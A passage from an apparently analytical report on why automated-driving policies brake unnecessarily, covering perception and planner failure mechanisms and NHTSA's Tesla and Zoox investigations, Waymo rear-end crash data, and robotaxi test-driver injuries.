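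The shifts were small, at most half a metre in each frame. On recorded traffic, Zhang and colleagues found that shifts of this size added up to about 1.4 m of error in the tracked position, which led to an average forecast error of roughly 3 to 5 m. An investigator who looks only at the detected boxes may therefore see nothing alarming. The problem is easier to see when a box stays in its own lane while its forecast path crosses the line.

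The opposite shift delayed braking. When a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane and the experimenters moved its perceived position outwards, the automated vehicle braked late in 4 of 10 cases, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. Making the system ignore vehicles near the lane edge would therefore prevent some false alarms but cause it to miss some real obstructions.

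These results show that the mechanism works, but not how often it happens on the road. The experimenters chose errors that consistently pushed in a harmful direction, whereas random errors partly cancel over successive frames. The simulated vehicle used lidar and separate modules for perception, tracking, prediction and speed control, and the experiment did not test end-to-end driving models.

### What tests of current end-to-end policies measure

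Tests that disturb the cameras of end-to-end planners are more relevant. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) compares planned paths before and after a change in the camera's position or angle. A pitch change of −10° raised the collision rate of one planner, VAD, from 0.22% to 0.88%, and that of another, SparseDrive, from 0.08% to 0.23%. Moving the camera one metre in depth affected SparseDrive more, raising its collision rate to 0.31% and the average distance between its path and the reference path from 0.61 m to 1.27 m.

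These planners clearly depend on camera geometry, but a 10° tilt is a hundred times the pitch error in the example above. Moving the camera by a metre is also different from misjudging an object's distance by a metre. With a 5° tilt, VAD's collision rate rose slightly to 0.28%, but its path moved a little closer to the reference.

A further weakness of the measurements for this purpose is that a planner can score well without reacting to anything it sees. AD-MLP, a comparison method that uses no camera images, had the smallest path error in every condition, at 0.29 m. The path error also has no sign, so stopping 5 m too early counts the same as stopping 5 m too late.

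*FlowAD* (2026) tests its planner by multiplying the camera and vehicle-position parameters by random factors between 0.95 and 1.05, and reports that it is more robust than SparseDrive. A 5% change in focal length alters a distance inferred from the image by about 5%, or 6 m at 120 m, so this disturbance is closer to a realistic calibration error. Neither test isolates a wrong distance estimate and reports the braking that follows, so they don't show how hard a current end-to-end policy would brake if an object 120 m away looked as if it were at 104 m. Measuring that would require a test that changes the apparent distance by a known amount and records the commanded deceleration.

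### Swerving when the distance is correct

A policy can swerve for an object outside its path even when it is given the object's exact position. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) showed this in *PlanT 2.0* with a learned planner that receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, which rules out perception errors. When they moved roadworks from the planner's lane to the opposite lane, the planned path still swung out as if the roadworks had not moved. The planner also changed its path when they put the roadworks beside the road.

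Gerstenecker and colleagues tested a planner that had learned to associate roadworks with a fixed manoeuvre, almost regardless of where the roadworks were. They attribute this to the training scenes, in which construction obstacles varied too little for the planner to need their exact location. When they removed the cones but left the main warning sign, the planner did not react to the obstacle at all. When it started too close to the obstacle, it repeated the same shape of lane change, and the planned path ran into the obstacle.

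The published examples show individual scenes and give no failure rate. They are still a reason not to blame depth estimation too quickly, because this planner scored highly on a standard benchmark. An engineer can check whether depth estimation or the planner is at fault by moving the obstacle sideways in simulation. If the manoeuvre stays the same when the obstacle is three metres outside the lane, better distance estimates will not fix it.

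### Averaging drivers who did different things

Imitation learning runs into difficulty when similar images came with different human actions. Suppose that in recordings of the dark shape on the motorway, 20% of drivers braked at 6 m/s² and 80% carried on. The drivers may have seen details that the camera did not capture, so the network cannot tell the two groups apart. If training penalises the square of the error, the best single output *a* minimises

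0.2·(6 − *a*)² + 0.8·*a*².

The answer is the mean, 1.2 m/s², a rate at which no driver in the recordings braked. A vehicle braking this gently from 30 m/s would still be travelling at 23 m/s after 150 m, so it would not stop in time if the object were a lorry. If the object were only a shadow, the vehicle would have slowed needlessly. Like easing off, gentle braking gains some time, but it becomes dangerous if it continues after what is ahead has become clear enough to require a decision.

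Averaging is much worse for steering. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an obstacle in the middle of the road that a car could pass on either side. If left and right are equally likely, the mean steering angle points straight at the obstacle.

A policy trained to minimise absolute error rather than squared error learns to output the median of the drivers' responses instead of the mean. In the motorway example the median is zero, so the policy does not brake. But if the share of drivers who braked rises from just under half to just over half, the output jumps from zero to 6 m/s², so a slight change in the image can produce a hard stop.

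Averaging can be seen in a histogram of decelerations from many drives. Human decelerations in such scenes form two peaks, one near zero and one near 6 m/s², while the policy's form a single peak between them. For steering, Michelmore and colleagues propose a test for individual images. They sample many versions of the network's weights and measure the share of versions whose steering angle is close to the chosen one. If half the versions steer 10° left, half steer 10° right and the chosen angle is zero, the share within 2° is zero, which shows that the chosen angle is a compromise between conflicting answers.

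The test takes 738 runs of the network for each image to estimate the share to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, according to the bound they use. That is practical when an engineer investigates a recorded incident, but demanding in a moving car. Their experiments covered only steering, with small greyscale images in a simulator.

### Switching between candidate paths

A policy can avoid averaging by scoring several complete paths and choosing one. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that assigns a probability to each path in a fixed set, and the vehicle follows the most probable one. The set is made by clustering recorded human paths. A path halfway between left and right poorly matches what any human driver did, so the network can give it a low probability.

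The choice can still change from one frame to the next. Suppose carrying on and braking at 6 m/s² have almost equal probabilities, and slight image noise makes braking the more probable option in 40% of frames. At 20 frames a second, the command would switch many times before the brakes could fully respond. The brakes would smooth these commands into a deceleration of about 2.4 m/s², again an average that the policy never chose. If the choice were between left and right paths, the same switching would make the vehicle waver while still heading towards the obstacle. If each choice lasts half a second instead, the follower sees the vehicle repeatedly brake hard and release.

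Choosing the single most probable path could also make a policy brake hard even when it gives carrying on a higher total probability. Ordinary driving is common in recordings and hard stops are rare, so the set may contain many nearly identical paths for carrying on but only one or two hard stops. If six versions of carrying on have a probability of 10% each and one hard stop has 15%, the policy chooses the hard stop, although carrying on has 60% in total. Shang and colleagues do not report this failure, and whether it occurs will depend on the set of paths and the training.

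Both problems are easy to detect if the system stores the probabilities of its candidate paths as well as the path it chose. In rapid switching, the chosen path jumps between frames while the scene barely changes and the leading probabilities are nearly equal. To find a stop that was chosen only because the alternatives split the probability, an engineer can add up the probabilities of all paths that amount to the same manoeuvre.

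### Learning to stay stopped

A policy that uses its own speed as an input can also learn to stay stopped when it should move. During a one-minute wait at a red light, a camera taking ten images a second records 600 images of a stationary car. If the driver presses the accelerator only in the last five, a network that always stays stopped at zero speed matches the driver in 99% of the images without having learned to respond to the light.

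This is known as the inertia problem, a form of causal confusion in which a network treats something that merely accompanies an action as its cause. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) measured it in simulation by counting failed drives in which the vehicle had applied no throttle for at least eight seconds before the time ran out. The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data, evidently because the extra recordings added more examples of waiting without enough variety to correct the habit. Most of the best results came from 10 hours of data rather than 100.

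Chance in training also affected how the policies drove. Codevilla and colleagues trained two copies of the same network on the same data, changing only the random seed. One copy collided with other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop a great deal, even where nothing threatened it. A developer who counted only collisions would have preferred the second copy, and one who tested only a single copy would have missed the difference.

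The network was small by current standards and used a single image at a time, so its failure rates are weak evidence about today's systems. But the incentive remains wherever recordings contain long waits. Learned inertia is dangerous when combined with a ghost, because the policy may brake briefly for a shadow, reach a low speed and then fail to pull away after the shadow has gone.

The eight-second criterion is a useful first search of the logs, after excluding red lights and queues. To confirm the cause, an engineer can keep the recorded image fixed and change only the network's speed input. If the policy commands acceleration when the input is 8 m/s but not when it is zero, the speed input is keeping the car stopped.

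### Planning for the worst prediction

Some planners use an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, and judge each path by the most pessimistic prediction. In 2020, Filos and others proposed such a planner for driving. This can help in unfamiliar scenes, where one network may detect a danger that the rest miss. But the planner also reacts to the most pessimistic mistake in the group. If each network independently raises a false alarm in 2% of scenes, at least one of five will do so in 9.6% of scenes, and at least one of ten in 18%.

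When the pessimistic predictions rule out every path, the vehicle stops. Trautman and Krause described a related failure in 2010 as the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot in a crowd finds no safe way forward and stands still. Uncertainty that grows with time is enough to cause it. Suppose a vehicle 2 m wide is approaching a 6 m gap between two other road users, and for every second the planner looks ahead, it extends the space it reserves for each of them into the gap by half a metre. The predicted gap is 3 m wide three seconds ahead and 1 m wide five seconds ahead, which is too narrow for the vehicle, even though the real road users might have kept their distance or made room.

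A less extreme approach uses the average of the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a policy on this measure in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*. It can favour braking even when the expected harm doesn't. In the earlier motorcycle example, carrying on (a 10% chance of 100 units of harm) had a lower expected harm than hard braking (a 60% chance of 80 units). But over the worst 10% of outcomes, the average harm is 100 units for carrying on and 80 for hard braking. Hard braking has the lower average whenever less than the worst 12.5% of outcomes are counted.

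This calculation at least includes the motorcycle. A planner that accounted only for what is ahead would assign no penalty to stopping, so pessimistic assumptions would always lead it to brake.

A safety filter can have a similar effect after the policy has chosen an action. Li and colleagues describe filters based on control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a vehicle may use up its safety margin. A simplified filter might require a vehicle to stay 80 m from a stationary object, run ten times a second and let the remaining margin shrink by at most 10% each time. At a true distance of 120 m, the margin is 40 m, so the vehicle may approach at up to 40 m/s. If a pitch error reduces the estimated distance to 104 m, the margin falls to 24 m and the permitted speed to 24 m/s. The filter would then make a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s brake suddenly, even though the policy had not proposed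 braking.

Li and colleagues argue that filters with fixed, conservative limits can cause premature braking and excessive yielding because they apply the same limits to confident and uncertain decisions. Their filter adjusts its strictness to the policy's uncertainty. They tested it in simulations of junctions without signals, which don't show how it would behave at motorway speeds.

Engineers can tell whether a filter caused the braking by comparing the command the policy proposed with the one the vehicle carried out. For an ensemble, the log should contain each network's prediction. If the braking disappears when an engineer leaves out one network and repeats the calculation, that network's pessimistic prediction caused it. The prediction may still have been correct, because that network may have been the only one to recognise a lorry.

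### Switching to a cautious controller

Another design measures the policy's uncertainty and hands control to a simpler, more cautious system when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold. An early example is *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling* (2018), by Choi, Lee and colleagues. They trained an aggressive driving policy in simulation and switched to a conservative controller with hand-written rules when model uncertainty was high. They tested the design with a virtual car among recorded traffic from a US highway and reported better safety than the methods they compared it with. If the recorded cars kept to their original paths, as is usual in such tests, the tests could not show how real drivers behind the car would react to a sudden change of controller.

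The network outputs several possible actions, each with a weight, a mean and a variance. Choi and colleagues split the total variance into two parts:

total variance = Σ *π*ₖ·*σ*ₖ² + Σ *π*ₖ·(*μ*ₖ − *m*)²,

where *π*ₖ is the weight of action *k*, *μ*ₖ its mean, *σ*ₖ² its variance and *m* the weighted average of the means. They treat the first part as data uncertainty and use the second, the spread between the actions, as a measure of model uncertainty.

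The spread can also be large in a familiar scene. If the network puts a weight of 0.8 on carrying on and 0.2 on braking at 6 m/s², the spread is 0.8 × 0.2 × 6² = 5.76, however many training images it has seen. The spread can also be large when the car could pass an obstacle on either side. A threshold meant to catch unfamiliar scenes could therefore trigger a handover because of ordinary depth ambiguity, and the cautious controller might then brake for the shadow.

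Choosing a threshold is difficult even with a good measure of uncertainty. The 2018 steering test by Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal showed that a threshold that catches most unsafe outputs can also flag many safe ones. Li and colleagues criticise such switches as dependent on the scenario and sensitive to hand-picked thresholds. If the uncertainty hovers around the threshold, control can also pass back and forth, with a jolt each time the two controllers disagree.

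Threshold switching is probably the easiest of these mechanisms to recognise. The command changes abruptly when the uncertainty crosses a fixed value, and the log shows a mode change. Repeating the scene with a slightly higher threshold should delay or prevent the braking.

### Training that treats lagging behind as safe

The training objective can make a policy cautious in a way that isn't visible in any single frame. Shang and colleagues note that a squared-error loss penalises a plan equally for running ahead of the human driver's path and for falling behind it. In emergency braking, they argue, running ahead may cause a collision with the vehicle in front, while plans that lag behind "tend to be safe". This is reasonable when there is a real obstacle and nobody close behind, but it overlooks the danger to a following driver when the vehicle ahead brakes earlier and harder than a human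 would.

Their method does not reward lagging without limit. It trains the policy partly on a safety score from a simulator,

score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5·*EP* + 5·*TTC* + 2·*C*) / 12,

where *NC* stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, *DAC* for staying on the drivable area, *EP* for progress, *TTC* for keeping an adequate time to collision and *C* for comfort. A plan that carries on past a shadow can score 1. One that slows needlessly and makes half the progress, with full marks for everything else, scores 0.79. A hard stop that gets nothing for progress or comfort scores 0.42. Needless braking therefore costs something in training, as long as the simulator knows that the shadow is a shadow.

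But the score has no term for how a following driver has to react. The needless hard stop scores 0.42 on an empty road. It could score the same with a motorcycle 0.7 seconds behind, even if the rider had to swerve, because the swerve affects neither the self-driving vehicle's progress nor its comfort. If the rider hit the vehicle, the collision might not count either, since *NC* covers only at-fault collisions.

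In a later training stage, Shang and colleagues train the policy on pairs of plans to prefer the better one. The rejected plan must score below a set threshold and be close to either the human path or the preferred plan. A mild but needless slowdown may score too high to be used as a rejected plan, and this stage would then not discourage it.

An engineer can find this bias by comparing the policy with human drivers in the same scenes and noting whether it is ahead of them or behind. A policy that has learned to hang back will fall behind the human path much more often than it runs ahead, including on clear roads where no object is ambiguous. An occasional ghost instead produces isolated gaps, each starting at a particular place in the recording.

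## Finding unnecessary braking in road records

Investigators can use logs to learn why a policy braked, but they must first find the event. A test fleet brakes hard for many reasons, most of them good. To find the unnecessary cases, an investigator extracts every braking event above a chosen deceleration, reconstructs what was on the road and labels the braking necessary or unnecessary. The investigator also records the gap to the vehicle behind and divides the number of unnecessary events by the miles driven. Each step can introduce errors, and the published records on Tesla, Zoox and Waymo each cover only some of the steps.

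### Extracting the braking events

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) is a good model for the search. The agency sent it to the robotaxi company Zoox after two motorcyclists had run into the back of Zoox vehicles. It asked how often the driving system had commanded braking with a peak deceleration above 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²). It requested three years of counts, broken down by month, operating area and whether a human supervisor was on board, along with the miles driven in each category.

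A search of this kind finds events that nobody complained about, but it depends heavily on the threshold. In the Tesla complaints that NHTSA investigated, cars typically lost 10–20 mph over one to three seconds. The average decelerations in that range, in m/s², are:

| Speed lost | Over 1 s | Over 2 s | Over 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 15 mph | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 20 mph | 8.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

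Five of the nine values are below 0.4 g. Peak deceleration is higher than the average, so searching by peak would find some of these events, but it could still miss a smooth loss of 15 mph over three seconds. A second criterion, such as any loss of 10 mph within three seconds, would catch that slowdown. That criterion will also catch much ordinary slowing for traffic, so engineers may have to review only a random sample of the milder events.

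The search should also record which system commanded the braking. In its Tesla investigation, NHTSA distinguished slowing by the cruise control from automatic emergency braking, which comes with audible and visual warnings. If the two are logged together, the emergency braking system's false alarms will be wrongly attributed to the driving policy.

Drivers also affect the record. Tesla owners typically pressed the accelerator when the car slowed for no reason, so the speed losses they reported depend on both the system and the driver. Without the driver's intervention, the car might have slowed much further. A quick override can also keep an event below the search threshold, leaving it out of the results. Engineers can estimate how much further the car would have slowed by simulating the scene from the moment of the override.

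### Reconstructing the scene and labelling the event

For each collision, NHTSA asked Zoox for a timeline starting 30 seconds beforehand, with video and data logs. It also asked for the measured trajectories of the road users that influenced the braking, their predicted paths, and the system's confidence in those predictions. The predicted paths are especially useful because they let an investigator distinguish an error in locating a road user from an error in predicting where it would go.

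Later frames are better evidence of whether an object existed than the policy's own object list, which may contain the mistake under investigation. If the vehicle drives unobstructed through the place where the policy detected a stationary object, that object almost certainly did not exist. This test is less reliable for anything that moves. The lane is also empty after a child steps towards the kerb and turns back, but braking for that child is sensible.

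Hindsight causes a related error. A reviewer who knows that the shape was a shadow will tend to think the policy should have known too, and one who knows that a crash followed may judge the braking more harshly. Each event therefore needs two labels. The first is whether the true scene required braking, which the reviewer can decide using the whole recording. The second is whether the braking was justified by what the vehicle could have known, which the reviewer should decide using only the recording up to the start of braking. Reviewers also need an "undetermined" option so that they don't have to guess on unclear cases.

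Even careful reviewers can produce a misleading count when unnecessary braking is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 hard-braking events were unnecessary. If reviewers recognise all 100 but also mislabel 2% of the other 9,900, they will label 298 events as unnecessary, 198 of them wrongly. A second, independent review of those 298 with the same error rate would leave about four wrong labels.

### Recording the follower and counting per mile

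For every event, the investigator should record the following vehicle's headway when the braking began, the smallest gap afterwards and how hard that vehicle had to brake. Without these measurements, near misses go unrecorded. NHTSA's detailed questions to Zoox covered only incidents that ended in contact with another road user. NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla for the initial and final speed, the average and maximum deceleration and the detected target in each incident. It also requested video and logs, but did not ask Tesla to list the gap behind the car.

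Many Tesla owners who complained said they feared a rear-end crash on a freeway, according to Fox 5 NY's *More than 750 complaints that Teslas brake for no reason*. Some may have had a car dangerously close behind, while others may have been alone on the road. The complaints alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, but footage from a rear camera could be.

The count should then be divided by the miles driven with the system engaged. It helps to split these miles by software version and road type, because a fleet that moves from city streets to motorways may brake differently even if its software stays the same. Complaints per month are a poor substitute for this rate, since they also depend on how many people have heard of the problem and know where to report it.

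A rate estimated from only a few events is imprecise. If the investigator finds two events in 100 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 events per 100 million miles. If the investigator finds none over that distance, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 100 million miles.

Comparisons with human drivers need particular care because robotaxi companies must report minor contacts that most drivers would never report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that the institute's researchers examined 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged and judged only 22% serious enough that a reasonable person would probably have called the police. Comparing all 736 with police records would make the automated vehicles look far worse than they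 were.

### Tesla: thousands of reports and no identified crash

NHTSA opened its Tesla investigation, PE22002, in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. It covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. According to the closing summary, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers reported sudden slowing at highway speeds with no vehicle ahead in their lane. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and the agency identified no collisions.

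The complaints to NHTSA show how much a count can depend on publicity. The agency had 99 at the end of 2021, 314 when it opened the investigation and 758 by 4 May 2022. (NHTSA's opening summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), gives 354 instead of 314.) About 32 complaints a week arrived from the start of 2022 until the opening, about 40 a week in the next eleven weeks, and about two a week over the following four years, bringing the total to 1,182. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage.

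Tesla had also released two software updates aimed at the braking, in February and March 2022. Incident reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have worked, but reports would show a similar decline if publicity faded or if owners got used to the braking and stopped reporting it. A rate per mile driven with the system engaged could help to separate these explanations. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage in 2022, but the agency's closing summary gives no such rate.

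Tesla held 25,731 reports, about 22 times as many as the regulator, NHTSA. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900 in total, so Tesla apparently had all but 169 of the complaints NHTSA had received. An outside investigator who relies on public complaints will see only a small part of what the manufacturer has.

But the 25,731 reports can include more than one about the same braking event, because NHTSA had told Tesla to count a customer complaint and a field report about the same incident separately. The agency's table lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If these cover all the reports, there are about seven reports per car on average, either because a car braked repeatedly or because one event generated several entries.

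The absence of reported crashes still limits how high the risk could be. If the 25,900 reports were all separate events, and any crash would have appeared among them, the risk of a crash was probably below about 1 in 8,600 per event. If each of the 3,547 cars had only one event, the bound is about 1 in 1,200. These bounds fit the earlier calculation that an attentive follower usually avoids a crash if the car ahead slows only briefly. They do not apply to a driverless car that keeps braking because nobody presses the accelerator. The reports could also omit collisions between two cars further back, which the Tesla driver might never learn of.

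Tesla may have had much better evidence. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) refers to 148 video clips that one of the investigations Tesla disclosed had classed as false-positive slowdowns. The agency asked for the peak and average deceleration, the duration, and the speeds before and after each slowdown. Labelled clips with measured braking are close to what the procedure above would produce, but lack the gap to the following vehicle. NHTSA's closing summary does not report the measurements or how many clips the reviewers examined to find the 148.

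Uncertainty about distance is a plausible cause of the Tesla braking, but nobody has documented it. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road, and NHTSA found that some of the data aligned with Tesla's switch from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, which left no radar distance to check the cameras against. However, a network can also brake because it mistakes a shadow for an object, with no particular error in distance. NHTSA asked Tesla about its tests on metal bridges, curves, changes of pitch, shadow patterns and glare near the horizon. The results might have distinguished these explanations, but the closing summary omits them. The investigation also pooled cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, so its totals do not describe any single driving policy.

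NHTSA closed the case without requiring action from Tesla, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It reasoned that the cars had stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

### Zoox: four collisions in a small fleet

The Zoox investigation, PE24015, began with two crashes in April 2024. Each involved a Toyota Highlander that Zoox had converted into a test vehicle, with a safety driver on board. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) records that both crashes happened in daylight, within the conditions Zoox had designed the system for, and that each left a motorcyclist with minor injuries.

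Zoox describes the crashes in the chronology it filed with its recall. In Las Vegas on 24 April, a Zoox vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. In San Francisco four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox vehicle and crossed from the left side of the vehicle's lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcyclist ran into the vehicle.

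The San Francisco case is unusual because the motorcyclist was both the apparent reason for the braking and the person it endangered. Slowing down for someone approaching from behind only closes the gap faster. NHTSA had noticed that in both crashes the vehicle braked for a road user whose front edge was not ahead of its own, and it asked Zoox how the system was designed to respond when another road user approached, overtook or passed the vehicle. An investigator can therefore search for every hard-braking event triggered by an object beside or behind the vehicle.

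Zoox gave NHTSA a set of hard-braking events selected from its logs by deceleration and other thresholds, and the agency concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, not just the original two. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) states that all four involved vulnerable road users, a group that includes motorcyclists and cyclists, and that three caused injuries. One collision did not have to be reported under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, so a search of reports filed under that order would have missed it.

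In March 2025, Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) gives the examples of a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. Zoox had already fixed the software on its test vehicles in July 2024 and on its driverless vehicles by 7 November 2024, months before the recall.

Zoox maintained during the investigation that neither problem was a defect or an unreasonable risk, because the situations were unlikely and the harm was minor. It said it filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position". It reported no cases of either problem after 28 April 2024, and none at all on its driverless robotaxis.

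Zoox's argument about likelihood could be correct, but testing it requires knowing how many times its vehicles met such situations and how often they braked. NHTSA requested counts and mileage that would help, but published neither in its closing summary. The argument about severity is weaker, because a motorcyclist who falls in traffic can easily suffer much worse than the minor injuries in the two April crashes. The absence of later crashes is also weak evidence that the repair worked, because crashes were already rare before it. The hard-braking data that Zoox submitted from before and after the update are more useful, and NHTSA accepted them as showing that the problem had been resolved.

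The published records do not list uncertainty about distance as a cause of any of the four collisions. For the Las Vegas crash, Zoox attributes the braking to excessive caution around a cyclist, which could have come from uncertainty about where the cyclist was or would go, or from too large a safety margin. In San Francisco, the documented cause is that the vehicle wrongly predicted a collision. An error in the motorcycle's measured position could have contributed to that prediction, but Zoox does not mention one. For the other two collisions, NHTSA gives too little detail to tell whether uncertainty about distance played a part.

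### Why the two investigations ended differently

The clearest difference is that people were hurt in the Zoox cases, whereas NHTSA identified no crashes in the Tesla cases. This is partly because NHTSA opened the Zoox investigation after reviewing reports of crashes that injured motorcyclists, and the Tesla investigation after reviewing complaints from owners.

The traffic behind the vehicles probably mattered too. The motorcyclists in the April crashes were accelerating or closing in quickly, and had little room or time to respond. The Tesla drivers typically ended the braking by pressing the accelerator. The Zoox vehicles also had people on board who could intervene, but they did not prevent either crash. When the braking is brief, a safety driver who has been watching for obstacles ahead may not realise in time that the danger is behind.

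Zoox's problem was also easier to define and repair. The company could describe two situations in which its software braked too hard and change how the software responded to them. Zoox owned the affected vehicles, as Claims Journal (2025) noted, so it could update all of them without involving private owners. The complaints about Tesla involved several driver-assistance systems, with no single cause evident. Few new reports were arriving by the time NHTSA closed the case.

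To compare the two systems, an investigator would need the rate of unnecessary braking and the gaps behind the vehicles, and NHTSA's closing summaries contain neither. The recall therefore does not show that Zoox braked needlessly more often per mile than Tesla, and Tesla's braking may have been harmful even though it did not lead to a recall.

### Waymo: 48 strikes from behind

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews crash reports that Waymo submitted between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. The newsletter selected 78 crashes that involved driverless Waymo vehicles and caused an injury or set off an airbag. It estimates that the fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

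In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind:

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Stopped at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

Understanding AI judged that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of the 78 crashes. It found only two rear-end crashes that may have involved phantom braking. In one, a Waymo stopped because it had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. In the other, the vehicle began to move, stopped again and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo gave no reason in its report.

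The figure of two in 48 is probably more precise than the evidence supports. The crash descriptions come from Waymo and seldom let an outsider judge how suddenly the vehicle slowed. The 24 crashes at stop signs and lights are the least suspicious, since a following driver should expect a stop there. The 19 in which the Waymo was moving or yielding deserve more attention, and their brake logs and rear-camera recordings would be the first to request.

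Understanding AI counts one further case separately. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes after a dog entered the road, and another vehicle then hit the Waymo from behind. The review considers it possible that sudden braking surprised the other driver. The published description does not include the distance to the vehicle behind or how much room the Waymo had to slow gently, so it is not enough to judge whether the manoeuvre was justified.

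When Waymo did seem to make a mistake, it was almost always excessive caution. The review's examples include a vehicle that stopped in a live lane of US 101 and another that stayed on a teenager's foot for more than eight minutes. A search for hard braking alone would miss both, because the errors were in deciding where or how long to stop.

Waymo's overall safety record is strong despite these mistakes. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the estimate (15 instead of an expected 404), but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it (88 instead of 169).

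That smaller reduction has a simpler explanation than needless braking. Waymo's human benchmark counts vehicles, so a rear-end crash between two cars counts twice, once for the car that hit and once for the car that was hit. If the 169 expected cases divide evenly, human-driven cars would have been hit from behind about 85 times. Understanding AI's 78 cases include none in which a Waymo ran into the back of another vehicle, which suggests that the Waymo was hit from behind in nearly all of Waymo's 88 cases. On these assumptions, other drivers hit Waymos from behind about as often as they hit human-driven cars, and almost the whole reduction comes from Waymos not running into the vehicle ahead.

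This rough calculation is evidence against a very large excess of rear-end crashes caused by unnecessary braking, but an excess of about a quarter could go undetected because of chance variation in a count of 88. Waymo's benchmark also excludes freeways, where hard braking can be most dangerous, and puts motorcycle crashes in a separate category from crashes between other vehicles. Crashes without contact with the Waymo do not count either, because police records would not list the Waymo as a crashed vehicle. Two of Understanding AI's 78 cases were of this type, including the one on US 101.

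It is unknown whether uncertainty about distance contributed to either of the possible phantom-braking crashes. In one, it is unclear whether the apparent emergency vehicle was there at all, and the stop in the other has no published explanation. In the Phoenix case, the car braked because of a dog, so no error in distance is needed to explain the braking.

### Injuries to test drivers

Hard braking can injure people inside the vehicle even when the road behind is empty. The technology news site TechCrunch examined records from the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, for people who test Waymo and Zoox vehicles. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that TechCrunch found at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden, unexpected braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025.

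BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* gives more detail from the same investigation. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, largely from aggressive braking. Braking that nobody could explain kept one Phoenix driver off work for over 150 days, and vehicles also braked hard for no clear reason on at least two further occasions. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist.

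None of these injuries required a collision, so the events might never appear in a crash database. Braking hard for debris that isn't there can be hazardous even when no vehicle is following, and an investigator who discards every such event will miss this hazard.

Workplace injury records are a poor basis for estimating how often a policy brakes needlessly. A strained neck shows that the braking was violent, but it may still have been necessary, and Zoox told TechCrunch that hard braking is sometimes needed. Drivers may also leave mild pain unreported, or notice it only after several abrupt stops. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, drove more test miles, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean the software got worse. Some of the Waymo injuries happened in service depots, not on public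 streets.

Some stops had a different cause. BGR describes "nogo" events, in which an internal problem shuts the driving system down completely and the vehicle stops suddenly. Such a stop can injure a test driver as badly as one for imaginary debris, but it may have nothing to do with how the policy perceived the road. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to match the time of each injury with the vehicle's fault log and braking command.

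According to SlashGear, current Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that the converted Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, two years after Zoox had updated them. Their accounts are consistent with the company's statement that the two recalled problems had not recurred, but they suggest that fixing those problems may have left other causes of needless braking in place. However, the accounts are not measurements, and test vehicles may run software that Zoox has not released to its robotaxis.

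No published account of these injuries shows that uncertainty about distance caused them. If the drivers saw the road correctly, the imaginary debris is evidence of a ghost, but the ghost could have come from a false sensor return, a misread patch of road or a small object placed at the wrong distance. Both companies' vehicles have lidar and radar as well as cameras, so a pure camera depth error is less likely than in a Tesla without radar. For the unexplained Waymo events, it is uncertain whether there was a ghost at all. Raw sensor data from the seconds before each injury could probably settle many of these cases, but OSHA injury records do not include it.

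## Checking what the vehicle does when it gives up and stops

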